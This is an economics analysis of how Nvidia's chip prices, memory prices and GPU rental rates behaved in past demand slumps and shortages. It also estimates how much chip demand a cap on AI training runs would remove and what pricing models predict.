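When orders dry up, a chip maker is left with parts and finished chips it can't sell. It has to write down their value in its accounts, and the loss counts as a direct cost. Its gross margin then falls even if every customer still pays full price. To see what happened to prices, we need to add the charge back:

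margin without the charge = (gross profit + charge) / revenue.

For example, a company that sells chips for $100 and spends $40 making them has a gross margin of 60%. If it also writes down $10 of unsold parts, the margin drops to 50%. Without the write-down, it would have to cut its prices by 20% for the margin to fall that far.

### The end of the cryptocurrency boom, 2018–19

In 2017 and early 2018, many people bought Nvidia's graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. When that demand disappeared, distributors and card makers were left with many unsold cards. NVIDIA (2019) blamed its poor results partly on "post-crypto excess channel inventory".

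NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell 46% from the previous quarter, to $954 million, in the three months that ended in January 2019. Total revenue fell 31%, and gross margin dropped from 60.4% to 54.7%. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results* attributes the margin drop to about $128 million in charges for excess memory, boards and other components. Without those charges, the margin would have been 60.5%. The previous quarter also included some charges, so the underlying margin had slipped a little, but there is no sign of a large general price cut.

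Nvidia mostly responded by selling less. It let distributors work through their stock and cut its outstanding orders for parts from $1.56 billion to $912 million in three months. Its inventory still grew from 65 to 143 days' worth of sales over the year.

Prices may have weakened later. NVIDIA (2019) reported a margin of 58.4% for the quarter that ended in April 2019, compared with 64.5% a year earlier. If lower prices caused the whole difference, prices fell by about 15%, but a change in product mix could explain part of it. NVIDIA (2020) reported margins of 63.6% for October 2019 and 64.9% for January 2020. The margin recovered within a year of its low point, while quarterly revenue was still slightly below its October 2018 level.

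This slump was mainly in gaming cards. Data center revenue also fell in the January quarter, by 14%, but was still 12% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia didn't publish a separate margin for its data center business.

### The gaming slump of 2022

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% in the quarter that ended in July 2022, as consumers bought fewer cards and cryptocurrency mining declined again. The company said it couldn't measure how much of the fall was due to mining. Its gross margin dropped from 65.5% to 43.5%.

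NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* attributes most of the 22-point drop in margin to a $1.34 billion charge. About $570 million was for stock on hand, about $650 million was for parts the company had agreed to buy but no longer needed and related penalties, and the rest was for warranties. NVIDIA (2022) traced the charges to long-term commitments it had made during a severe shortage of components. Without the charge, the margin would have been 63.5%, so the charge accounts for 20 of the 22 points.

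Real price cuts probably account for some of those two points. Nvidia reported that it had started "pricing programs" with its distributors and card makers, which suggests discounts. Excluding the charge, the products Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $2.45 billion. At the previous margin of 65.5%, they would have sold for $7.10 billion, about $395 million more than they did. If gaming discounts explain the whole gap, gaming customers paid about 16% less than before. The true discount could have been larger, because data center products probably had higher margins, and their growing share of sales would have offset part of the fall in Nvidia's overall margin.

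Nvidia forecast that its margin would return to 62.4% in the next quarter, but it reported 53.6% after another inventory charge of about $700 million. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 65%. By August 2023, AI had transformed the company's business, and NVIDIA (2023) forecast a margin of 71.5% for the October quarter. Because of the AI boom, we can't know how long Nvidia could have held its prices in a weak market.

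A future slump could reduce Nvidia's reported margin much more than the 2022 slump did, without lowering the prices buyers pay. In July 2022, Nvidia's outstanding supply commitments were $9.2 billion, or 1.4 times that quarter's revenue. In October 2026, its purchase commitments were $390 billion, or 3.4 times quarterly revenue. The $650 million charge in 2022 was about 7% of outstanding commitments. A 7% charge in October 2026 would have been about $27 billion, enough to take 24 percentage points off the quarter's margin even if prices had stayed the same.

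### The H20 and the loss of Chinese sales, 2025

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and for parts it had agreed to buy. Its gross margin fell from 73.0% in the January quarter to 60.5% in the April quarter. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 70.7%.

Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, or roughly 15% of what it would otherwise have sold. Although it lost a large market, its margin still rose to 72.4% that quarter and 73.4% in the next, with no visible price cut elsewhere.

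The H20 restriction resembles a training cap more than the two gaming slumps do, because the law blocked sales to buyers who still wanted the product. But customers outside China wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so it had little reason to lower its prices. A training cap would reduce demand from those customers too.

### The memory downturn of 2022–23

Memory makers had a much harder time when demand for phones and personal computers fell in 2022. Ordinary memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron is nearly interchangeable, so buyers can easily switch to whichever charges least. A memory factory also costs almost as much to run half-empty as full, so each company has a reason to keep selling at low prices.

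Micron's average price for DRAM, the main type of working memory, fell by about 20% in each of two consecutive quarters. Its gross margin fell from 46.7% in the quarter that ended in early June 2022 to −32.7% in the quarter that ended in early March 2023, when direct costs exceeded revenue. Without a $1.4 billion inventory write-down, the margin would still have been just 6%. The write-down also reflected falling prices, since Micron had to value its stock at the price it expected to get.

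| Episode | Quarterly revenue | Gross margin | Low point without the charge | Time from low point to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2018–19 | −31% | 60.4% to 54.7% | 60.5% | Less than a year |
| Nvidia, 2022 | −19% | 65.5% to 43.5% | 63.5% | About a year, helped by AI demand |
| Nvidia, 2025 | +12% | 73.0% to 60.5% | 70.7% | Six months |
| Micron, 2022–23 | −57% | 46.7% to −32.7% | 6% | More than two and a half years |

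Micron's underlying margin fell by about 40 percentage points, while Nvidia's fell by about two at worst. Part of this difference is due to the size of the shock, since Micron lost more than half its revenue and Nvidia at most a third. But falling demand also seems to lower prices much more when several sellers have spare capacity to make the same thing. Nvidia faces stronger rivals in accelerators in 2026 than it did in earlier slumps, but switching to their chips is much harder than switching between brands of memory.

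Memory is also the largest part of an accelerator's cost, so if AI demand fell, memory could become cheaper before Nvidia had to accept a smaller markup. SK Hynix's five-year supply agreements would slow the fall in memory prices because they include negotiated price ranges.

### Falling rents, 2023–25

The GPU rental market is more like the memory chip market than Nvidia's own business. Many cloud companies offer exactly the same chip. Once they have bought it, the main cost they can avoid by leaving it idle is electricity, about 10 cents an hour for a chip that uses 1,000 watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company with idle chips can gain by accepting almost any rent above that.

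SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The table's composite index combines prices from many cloud companies and marketplaces. On-demand customers can rent without a long commitment. The ranges, in dollars per GPU-hour, cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis collected.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
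|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite index fell by 57%. The midpoint of the one-year range fell by 43%, from about $2.98 to $1.70 per H100-hour. This second decline would have cut the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, which needs about 280 million H100-hours, from roughly $830 million to $480 million.

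Demand for AI computing grew throughout this period, but rents fell because supply grew faster and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) adds that cloud companies were competing to keep their chips in use before the next generation arrived.

H100 rents fell 43%, but Nvidia kept almost all of its markup. Its gross margin was 73.4% in October 2025, compared with 74.0% two years earlier under the same accounting rules. Some of the fall in rents was due to aging, since a three-year-old chip should rent for less than a new one. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the price of new accelerators dropped by anything close to 43%.

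### The shortage of 2026

The midpoint for one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, coding assistants, and image and video generation. By March, it was hard to find any H100, H200 or B200 capacity. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 Hopper chips, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, so they got almost no discount for the chips' age.

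Higher server prices made the shortage worse. As memory became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, according to SemiAnalysis. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or canceling new data centers, so even fewer chips came onto the rental market.

List prices moved more slowly. According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, and when demand rises, they raise them only after their chips are fully rented. Contract rents had been rising for months before Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20% in mid-2026, an increase reported by ARPU. Some customers had received notices of higher server prices by August, but Nvidia revised its own pricing only for fiscal 2028, and its gross margin stayed near 75% until October.

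Rents for newer chips rose and fell several times during the year. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says B200 rents reached $6.11 an hour on May 30 on an index run by the data company Ornn, then slipped in June. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted they would return to their peak. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and November.

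H200 rents rose about 160% between January and late October 2026, according to one series, while H100 rents rose only about 35%. The two chips have the same basic processor, but the H200's extra memory is useful for running very large models, so demand for inference may explain much of the difference. A follower that could train on H100s would have avoided most of the increase.

### Why rental indexes disagree

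Different indexes often give very different prices for the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. Completed rentals from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, 29% more. The samples and dates differed, so the gap doesn't measure discounts exactly, but it shows that an advertised price can be well above what customers usually pay.

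Prices also depend on contract length, and longer commitments are usually cheaper. In March 2026, the SemiAnalysis composite index was $2.80, while the midpoint for one-year contracts was $2.35. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price to secure chips for the future.

Indexes can even differ on whether prices have changed. The SemiAnalysis composite hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contracts rose 38%. The composite gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, whose listed prices change infrequently, limits how far a single price can move in one step, and blends in new survey data gradually. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who heads the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said that neoclouds' on-demand prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15%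 to 20% since January.

SemiAnalysis argues that one-year contracts are the best early sign of a shortage because contracts make up most of the rental market by value, and smaller companies compete for the one-year ones with large AI labs that need extra capacity. Its figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against transactions. But it helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in the market it measures.

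S&P Global introduced 16 standardized daily prices for GPU computing in December 2026, according to the Chinese-language report *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). They cover four Nvidia chips, with separate prices for on-demand use and for cheaper rentals that the provider can interrupt. S&P Global gives each price both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. The prices will be most useful if cloud companies and their customers use them in contracts.

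### Who kept the gain

Cloud companies that already owned chips gained most directly from the rise in rents. An increase from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour adds about $5,700 a year in revenue from a chip in constant use. That is more than a fifth of the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as the price of an H100 or H200 in 2025. Companies with short contracts benefited soonest because they could raise the rent when each contract ended, while a company that had signed five-year leases in 2024 had to wait for those leases to end.

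Some of the gain from higher rents also went to customers who had signed leases early. An AI developer that had agreed to pay $1.70 an hour could train at that price or sublet at the higher market rate. SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts to other companies.

When demand rose, server makers and memory makers gained by charging higher prices. Nvidia's gross margin barely changed, so its gain came mainly from selling more chips. Its newer revenue-sharing agreements with cloud companies could give it a larger share of the gains in future shortages.

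AI developers who needed new capacity paid for much of this, and they couldn't easily pass the cost on to their customers. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices during 2026 to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% over roughly the same period in which B200 rents rose 48%. Rents could therefore rise a long way without a matching rise in what AI companies charged. These figures don't prove that developers lost money on each sale, because more efficient software can reduce the GPU-hours needed per token.

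### Falling rents in November 2026

Rental prices began to fall again in the autumn of 2026. Parekh reports that by late November the B300's price on Ornn's index had fallen 24% since mid-October. The H200's had fallen 16% and the B200's about 9% since the start of November. If the two price series for the H200 moved together, it would still have rented for about twice its January price.

SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its prices for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Large customers were already paying about the lower price, so smaller ones had been paying 25–55% more. SpaceX removed that premium within weeks of the market weakening. Small renters therefore gained first, which is encouraging for followers that can't negotiate the terms large AI companies get.

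Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price of $6.53. SpaceX's contracts allow either side to leave with 90 days' notice, so it had to find new tenants quickly.

Part of the fall in chip rents came from regulation. New US rules prevent Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and SemiAnalysis expects suppliers to redirect some of those chips to the United States, which can lower prices for other renters. Supply is also growing quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the new rules.

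The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that was testing the assumption of insatiable demand. Nvidia had not visibly cut its prices by then and was still forecasting record revenue for the January quarter. If the surplus lasts, cloud companies will have less reason to pay Nvidia's current prices for their next orders. But a few weeks of lower rental rates after such a steep rise are too little evidence to predict that it will last.

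Long leases can add to a surplus because tenants who no longer need their chips try to sublet them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that this was already happening in December 2026. AI labs hold most of the four- and five-year leases, according to SemiAnalysis. If a training cap left the labs with more computing power than they could use, they would still owe rent, and subletting the chips could make training cheaper for followers before Nvidia lowered its prices.

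## How much chip demand a training cap would remove

A training cap frees chips only if AI companies would otherwise have used them for runs above the limit. Companies divide their computing power among inference, research and the final training runs that produce the models they release. Research includes the experiments, data generation and abandoned models that come before a final run.

### Where the computing power goes

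Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Only about $480 million of the R&D spending paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. That is about 7% of its total compute spending.

The largest item was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The run would have cost $130 million with all three inputs at their lowest and $1.19 billion with all three at their highest, which is still less than a fifth of the year's compute spending. The annual totals are also uncertain, because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include forecasts for the last quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

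Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

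OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show that it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue", probably mostly for inference. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also owes Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If the $6.05 billion includes all of that share, OpenAI spent only about $3.4 billion on inference, and R&D made up about three-quarters of its spending on Microsoft compute.

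For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports from late 2025 to estimate $4.1 billion of R&D compute and $2.7 billion of inference that year.

| Company and period | R&D compute, including final runs | Inference | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn (74%) | $1.8bn (26%) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6bn (64%) | $6.0bn (36%) | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn (60%) | $2.7bn (40%) | – |
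| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | – | 12.3% |

Inference probably took a larger share in 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter as $9.9 billion, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic reports that expense as a single figure, so inference's share has to be estimated. In 2025, the company spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. Unless that had fallen below 29 cents by the third quarter of 2026, inference made up more than half of that quarter's expense.

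Nvidia and the large cloud companies don't separate training from inference in their accounts, so the developers' figures are the best guide to the split.

### From final runs to chip demand

Suppose that final runs take 10% of compute, a cap stops all of them, and half of the chips move to work that would otherwise not have been done. Direct demand for compute then falls by 5%:

fall in demand = f × (1 − r) = 10% × (1 − 50%) = 5%,

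where f is the share of compute that the cap stops and r is the share of that compute that moves to new work. Both inputs are assumptions. OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests a slightly lower f, while nobody has measured r.

A chip counts toward r only if its new work is additional. If a company moves 1,000 chips from training to inference and then cancels an order for 1,000 inference chips, demand falls just as much as if the training chips had stood idle.

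The table shows how much the result depends on what the cap stops. The last row assumes that OpenAI's research would have had no purpose without the final training runs.

| Compute that the cap stops | No new work | Half moves to new work | All moves to new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (OpenAI's final runs, 2024) | −7% | −3.5% | 0 |
| 10% (assumed) | −10% | −5% | 0 |
| 74% (all of OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024) | −74% | −37% | 0 |

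Those percentages apply to a company like OpenAI. Worldwide, the effect would be smaller, because the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, smaller AI companies and the systems that recommend posts and videos. If a cap affected only the top five, the 5% fall in their demand would reduce world demand by less than 2.5%.

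The industry could make up such a loss quickly if it kept growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, growth would offset a 5% fall in three weeks and a 37% fall in about six months.

### Four ways to design the cap

The effect on purchases depends on how high the cap is and whether the agreement also limits hardware.

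| Design | Purchases that would stop | Purchases that could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cap near today's largest run | Chips for larger single runs | Chips for inference, experiments and more runs of the permitted size |
| Cap far below today's largest run | Chips for all frontier-scale runs and some of the research behind them | Chips for inference, small experiments and small runs |
| Cap with a limit on chip production | Everything beyond the quota, whatever its use | Purchases within the quota |
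| Cap with a limit on data centers | Chips that buyers have no permitted space or power to run | Replacements for older chips |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the published limits, is probably closest to the first design. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 imply that its training run used between 3 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs, and those of 2026 may be larger than GPT-4.5's.

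A cap at this level removes future growth in training, so its effect would build up gradually. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Suppose a company spends $100 on compute, including $10 on final runs, and both amounts would triple each year without a cap. If the cap holds final runs at $10 and the company doesn't spend the difference on other compute, it spends $280 instead of $300 after one year, or 7% less. After two years, it spends $820 instead of $900, or 9% less. The reduction can't exceed the 10% that final runs would have taken, unless the company also cuts its research or expects fewer users.

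A cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would affect many more models. Epoch AI's estimates range from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ for its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, so the lower cap would probably rule out training even the smaller model again. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, OpenAI's 2024 budget for final runs would have paid for nearly 500 runs at the lower cap, but a company would probably have little use for so many small models.

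A low cap could also reduce research spending. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024, and part of that went to experiments that prepare for a large run. Some of those experiments would exceed a low cap, and others would have little value if the large run were illegal. But companies might spend more on experiments if better algorithms became their main way to improve a model. MIRI's agreement would prevent much of that work too, by restricting research on more efficient training.

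Limits on hardware directly reduce chip sales, but only some reduce demand. If governments limit chip production, Nvidia sells fewer chips, but buyers still want as many as before. If governments instead limit the number of data centers or the power they use, buyers want fewer chips because they can't run them. They may still pay for newer chips that do more work with the same electricity. A limit on data centers therefore affects prices like a drop in demand, while a limit on production creates a shortage.

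### Why demand might hardly fall

OpenAI trained its flagship model GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Yet its spending on R&D compute roughly doubled, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $10.6 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly triple its total compute spending in 2025. A smaller final training run therefore doesn't have to reduce a company's demand for chips. But OpenAI was still free to plan larger runs later, and a lasting cap would remove that reason to keep buying chips.

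Inference could absorb many of the chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it used $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, according to Sacra. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand.

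Final runs look small next to that spending. At ten percent of OpenAI's $50 billion and of Anthropic's annual rate of about $40 billion, they would come to about $9 billion a year. The comparison is rough because developers pay rent over several years while cloud companies pay for their chips up front, and because it leaves out Google and Meta, which also train large models. Even so, a cap that affected only final runs would remove a small part of the market.

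SpaceX has shown that a company can find new uses for a very large number of chips. It built data centers for its own AI models, then rented out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which should make it easier to move chips from training to inference.

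But SpaceX found tenants during a severe shortage. A cap would push several large developers to look for new uses at the same time, perhaps in a weaker market like that of November 2026. Contracts can also restrict how companies reassign their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that AI developers may not control the cloud capacity that serves their models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and so may not be able to use it for research. A cap would require a move in the opposite direction, but the example shows that a company can't always use its compute wherever it likes.

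Lower training costs could even increase demand for inference. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their profits with and without training costs, because training affects them so much. If a cap reduced those costs, competition might push the companies to lower prices, and users might buy more.

### Why orders could fall sharply

Chip sales depend on how much computing capacity buyers expect to need later, so a change in expectations can affect sales much more than idling a few training clusters would. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year. If the world has 100 units of capacity and expects to need 260 a year later, it has to buy 160, ignoring the replacement of old chips. The table shows how purchases change with the capacity buyers expect to need.

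| Capacity needed in a year | Purchases | Change in purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 160 | none |
| 247 (5% less) | 147 | −8% |
| 180 (half the expected growth) | 80 | −50% |
| 100 (no growth) | 0 | −100% |

In the third row, buyers still want 80% more capacity than they have, yet chip sales fall by half.

AI companies are planning for growth. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion under its commitments, about half of it by the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by September 2026, according to Sacra. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and they can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes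 clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

In April, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company was making its largest compute commitment so far "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth", according to Quartz.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that capital spending by five cloud companies that buy the chips (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep buying at that pace, they would then need to use savings or raise outside money. Investors might be less willing to provide that money if they expected a cap to reduce future AI revenue.

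Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. Blodget argues in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026) that this slowdown helped cause a collapse in the shares of CoreWeave and similar companies, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to buy chips. He also blames rising interest rates, so the fall in share prices doesn't measure the effect of slower growth alone.

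A cap would reduce growth most if people are using AI more because models keep improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of Anthropic's slowdown to models that compared poorly with its rivals'. But customers who leave Anthropic for OpenAI still need chips, so the slowdown is evidence that quality affects market share more than total use. A cap that applied to every company would limit how far any of them could pull ahead through larger training runs.

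Models would also keep improving under a cap if companies found better algorithms and data. People might find new uses for existing models, since businesses often take years to adopt a technology. Nobody knows how quickly use would grow if training runs stopped getting larger. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than raw computing power, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Use would have to grow at least that fast for companies to need all the new chips they planned to buy.

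Existing contracts would delay a fall in orders. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, almost twice what it would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had more than enough cash and short-term investments to cover this. Agreements for later years are more likely to be canceled or postponed, since suppliers have yet to make most of the chips for them. Forlini reports that $125–150 billion of Anthropic's commitments cover capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031. A cap announced in 2027 could therefore leave Nvidia's sales almost unchanged for a year or more while cloud companies canceled or postponed later orders.

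## What pricing models predict when demand falls

A sharp fall in orders wouldn't necessarily make chips cheaper. A vendor that loses half its customers can cut its price to win some of them back, or keep its price and sell half as many chips. An example with round numbers shows when each choice is more profitable.

### A single seller

Suppose a single vendor makes accelerators for $10,000 each. At a price of p thousand dollars, buyers want 70 − p thousand chips a year, so they want 30,000 chips at $40,000 and none at $70,000. The vendor's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is

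profit = (p − 10) × (70 − p).

Profit is zero at a price of $10,000, where the vendor earns nothing on each chip, and at $70,000, where nobody buys. The profit curve is symmetric between those prices, so it peaks halfway, at $40,000. At that price the vendor earns $900 million and has a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's. At $35,000 or $45,000 it would earn $875 million.

Now suppose a training cap halves demand at every price. The vendor's profit becomes

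profit = (p − 10) × (70 − p) / 2.

Profit is half what it was at every price, so it still peaks at a price of $40,000. The vendor sells 15,000 chips instead of 30,000, and the remaining buyers pay the same price as before.

The economist Abba Lerner published the general rule in 1934. For a single seller that maximizes its profit,

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / ε,

where marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit and ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. At $40,000, a 1% increase is $400 and loses the vendor 400 of its 30,000 sales, or 1.33%. One divided by 1.33 is 75%, the vendor's margin. After demand halves, the same increase loses it 200 of 15,000 sales, which is again 1.33%. The best price depends on how sensitive the remaining buyers are to price, and their number doesn't matter.

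A cap could also change the mix of buyers. The table compares the halving with two cases in which 20,000 potential buyers leave.

| Buyers who leave | Best price | Chips sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 30,000 | $900m |
| Half of the buyers at every price | $40,000 | 15,000 | $450m |
| The 20,000 who would pay $50,000–70,000 | $30,000 | 20,000 | $400m |
| The 20,000 who would pay $30,000–50,000 | $50,000 | 20,000 | $800m |

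When the keenest buyers leave, nobody will pay more than $50,000, and the vendor's best price is halfway between that and the unit cost. When the buyers in the middle leave, the vendor does better by charging the 20,000 keenest buyers $50,000 each, because it would have to go below $30,000 to attract anyone else.

A training cap could fit either case. AI companies racing to train the best model may be willing to pay the most for chips, because they could lose their business if they fall behind. If a cap ends that race, chip prices should fall. But companies that run models for paying customers also bid high for chips in 2026, and they may cut back on experiments first when chips become expensive. If a cap mainly removes that more price-sensitive demand, the remaining buyers could pay more.

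### When chips are scarce

The vendor in the example can make as many chips as it likes, but real supply takes years to change. Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that its supplier Kinsus would more than triple the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's substrates, the layered boards that chips sit on. Production will start in the second half of 2027, and the full increase is planned for the third quarter of 2028.

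Suppose the vendor can get only 20,000 chips a year. Buyers want that many when 70 − p = 20, so the price is $50,000. The extra $10,000 is a scarcity premium that exists only because the vendor can't make the 30,000 chips it would prefer to sell. If demand halves, the vendor goes back to charging $40,000 and sells 15,000 chips, leaving a quarter of its capacity idle. It could sell all 20,000 by charging $30,000, but its profit would be $400 million instead of $450 million.

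The last column of the table shows what would happen if many small companies owned the 20,000 chips and competed to sell them.

| Fall in demand | Price with a single seller | Price with many small sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $48,900 | $48,900 |
| 20% | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 33% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $30,000 |

A cap on final training runs alone might reduce demand by roughly 5%, which would lower the price by only 2%. A single seller stops cutting its price once the scarcity premium has gone, while small sellers keep cutting theirs until they have sold everything. Many cloud companies compete in the rental market, so a large fall in demand should lower rents further than it lowers Nvidia's prices. If an agreement also halved chip production, to 10,000 a year, the price would stay at $50,000.

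Nvidia rations its chips, which suggests that it leaves part of the scarcity premium to other companies. SemiAnalysis shares this view. In the example, the vendor would sell 20,000 chips for $40,000 each to cloud companies whose customers value them at $50,000. When demand halves, the cloud companies lose the extra $10,000 per chip and the vendor's price doesn't change. Developers who rent chips pay less, while a government that buys its own gets them sooner at the same price.

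Shortages can also attract speculators. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, which led some buyers to hoard chips. Hoarders add to demand while they expect prices to rise, then add to supply when they sell, so prices may fall faster than they would from the change in actual use alone.

### Adding rivals

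Competition lowers the price in this example even when demand stays the same. Economists usually start with a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which each company decides how much to produce, assuming its rivals' output won't change.

Suppose two vendors can each make the same chip for $10,000 and have no shortage of parts. If they produce q₁ and q₂ thousand chips, the price is 70 − q₁ − q₂ and the profit of one of them is

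profit = q₁ × (60 − q₁ − q₂).

This is zero when q₁ is 0 or 60 − q₂, so the best output is halfway between, at (60 − q₂) / 2. The other vendor makes the same calculation. Both are satisfied only when each produces 20,000 chips, for a total of 40,000 and a price of $30,000. With three vendors, each makes 15,000 and the price falls to $25,000. In general, for n equal vendors,

price = 10 + 60 / (n + 1).

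Both vendors keep output low enough that the price stays above cost, because each extra chip a vendor sells lowers the price of all its others. The model's price formula doesn't include the size of the market, so if demand halves, each vendor halves its output and the price stays the same.

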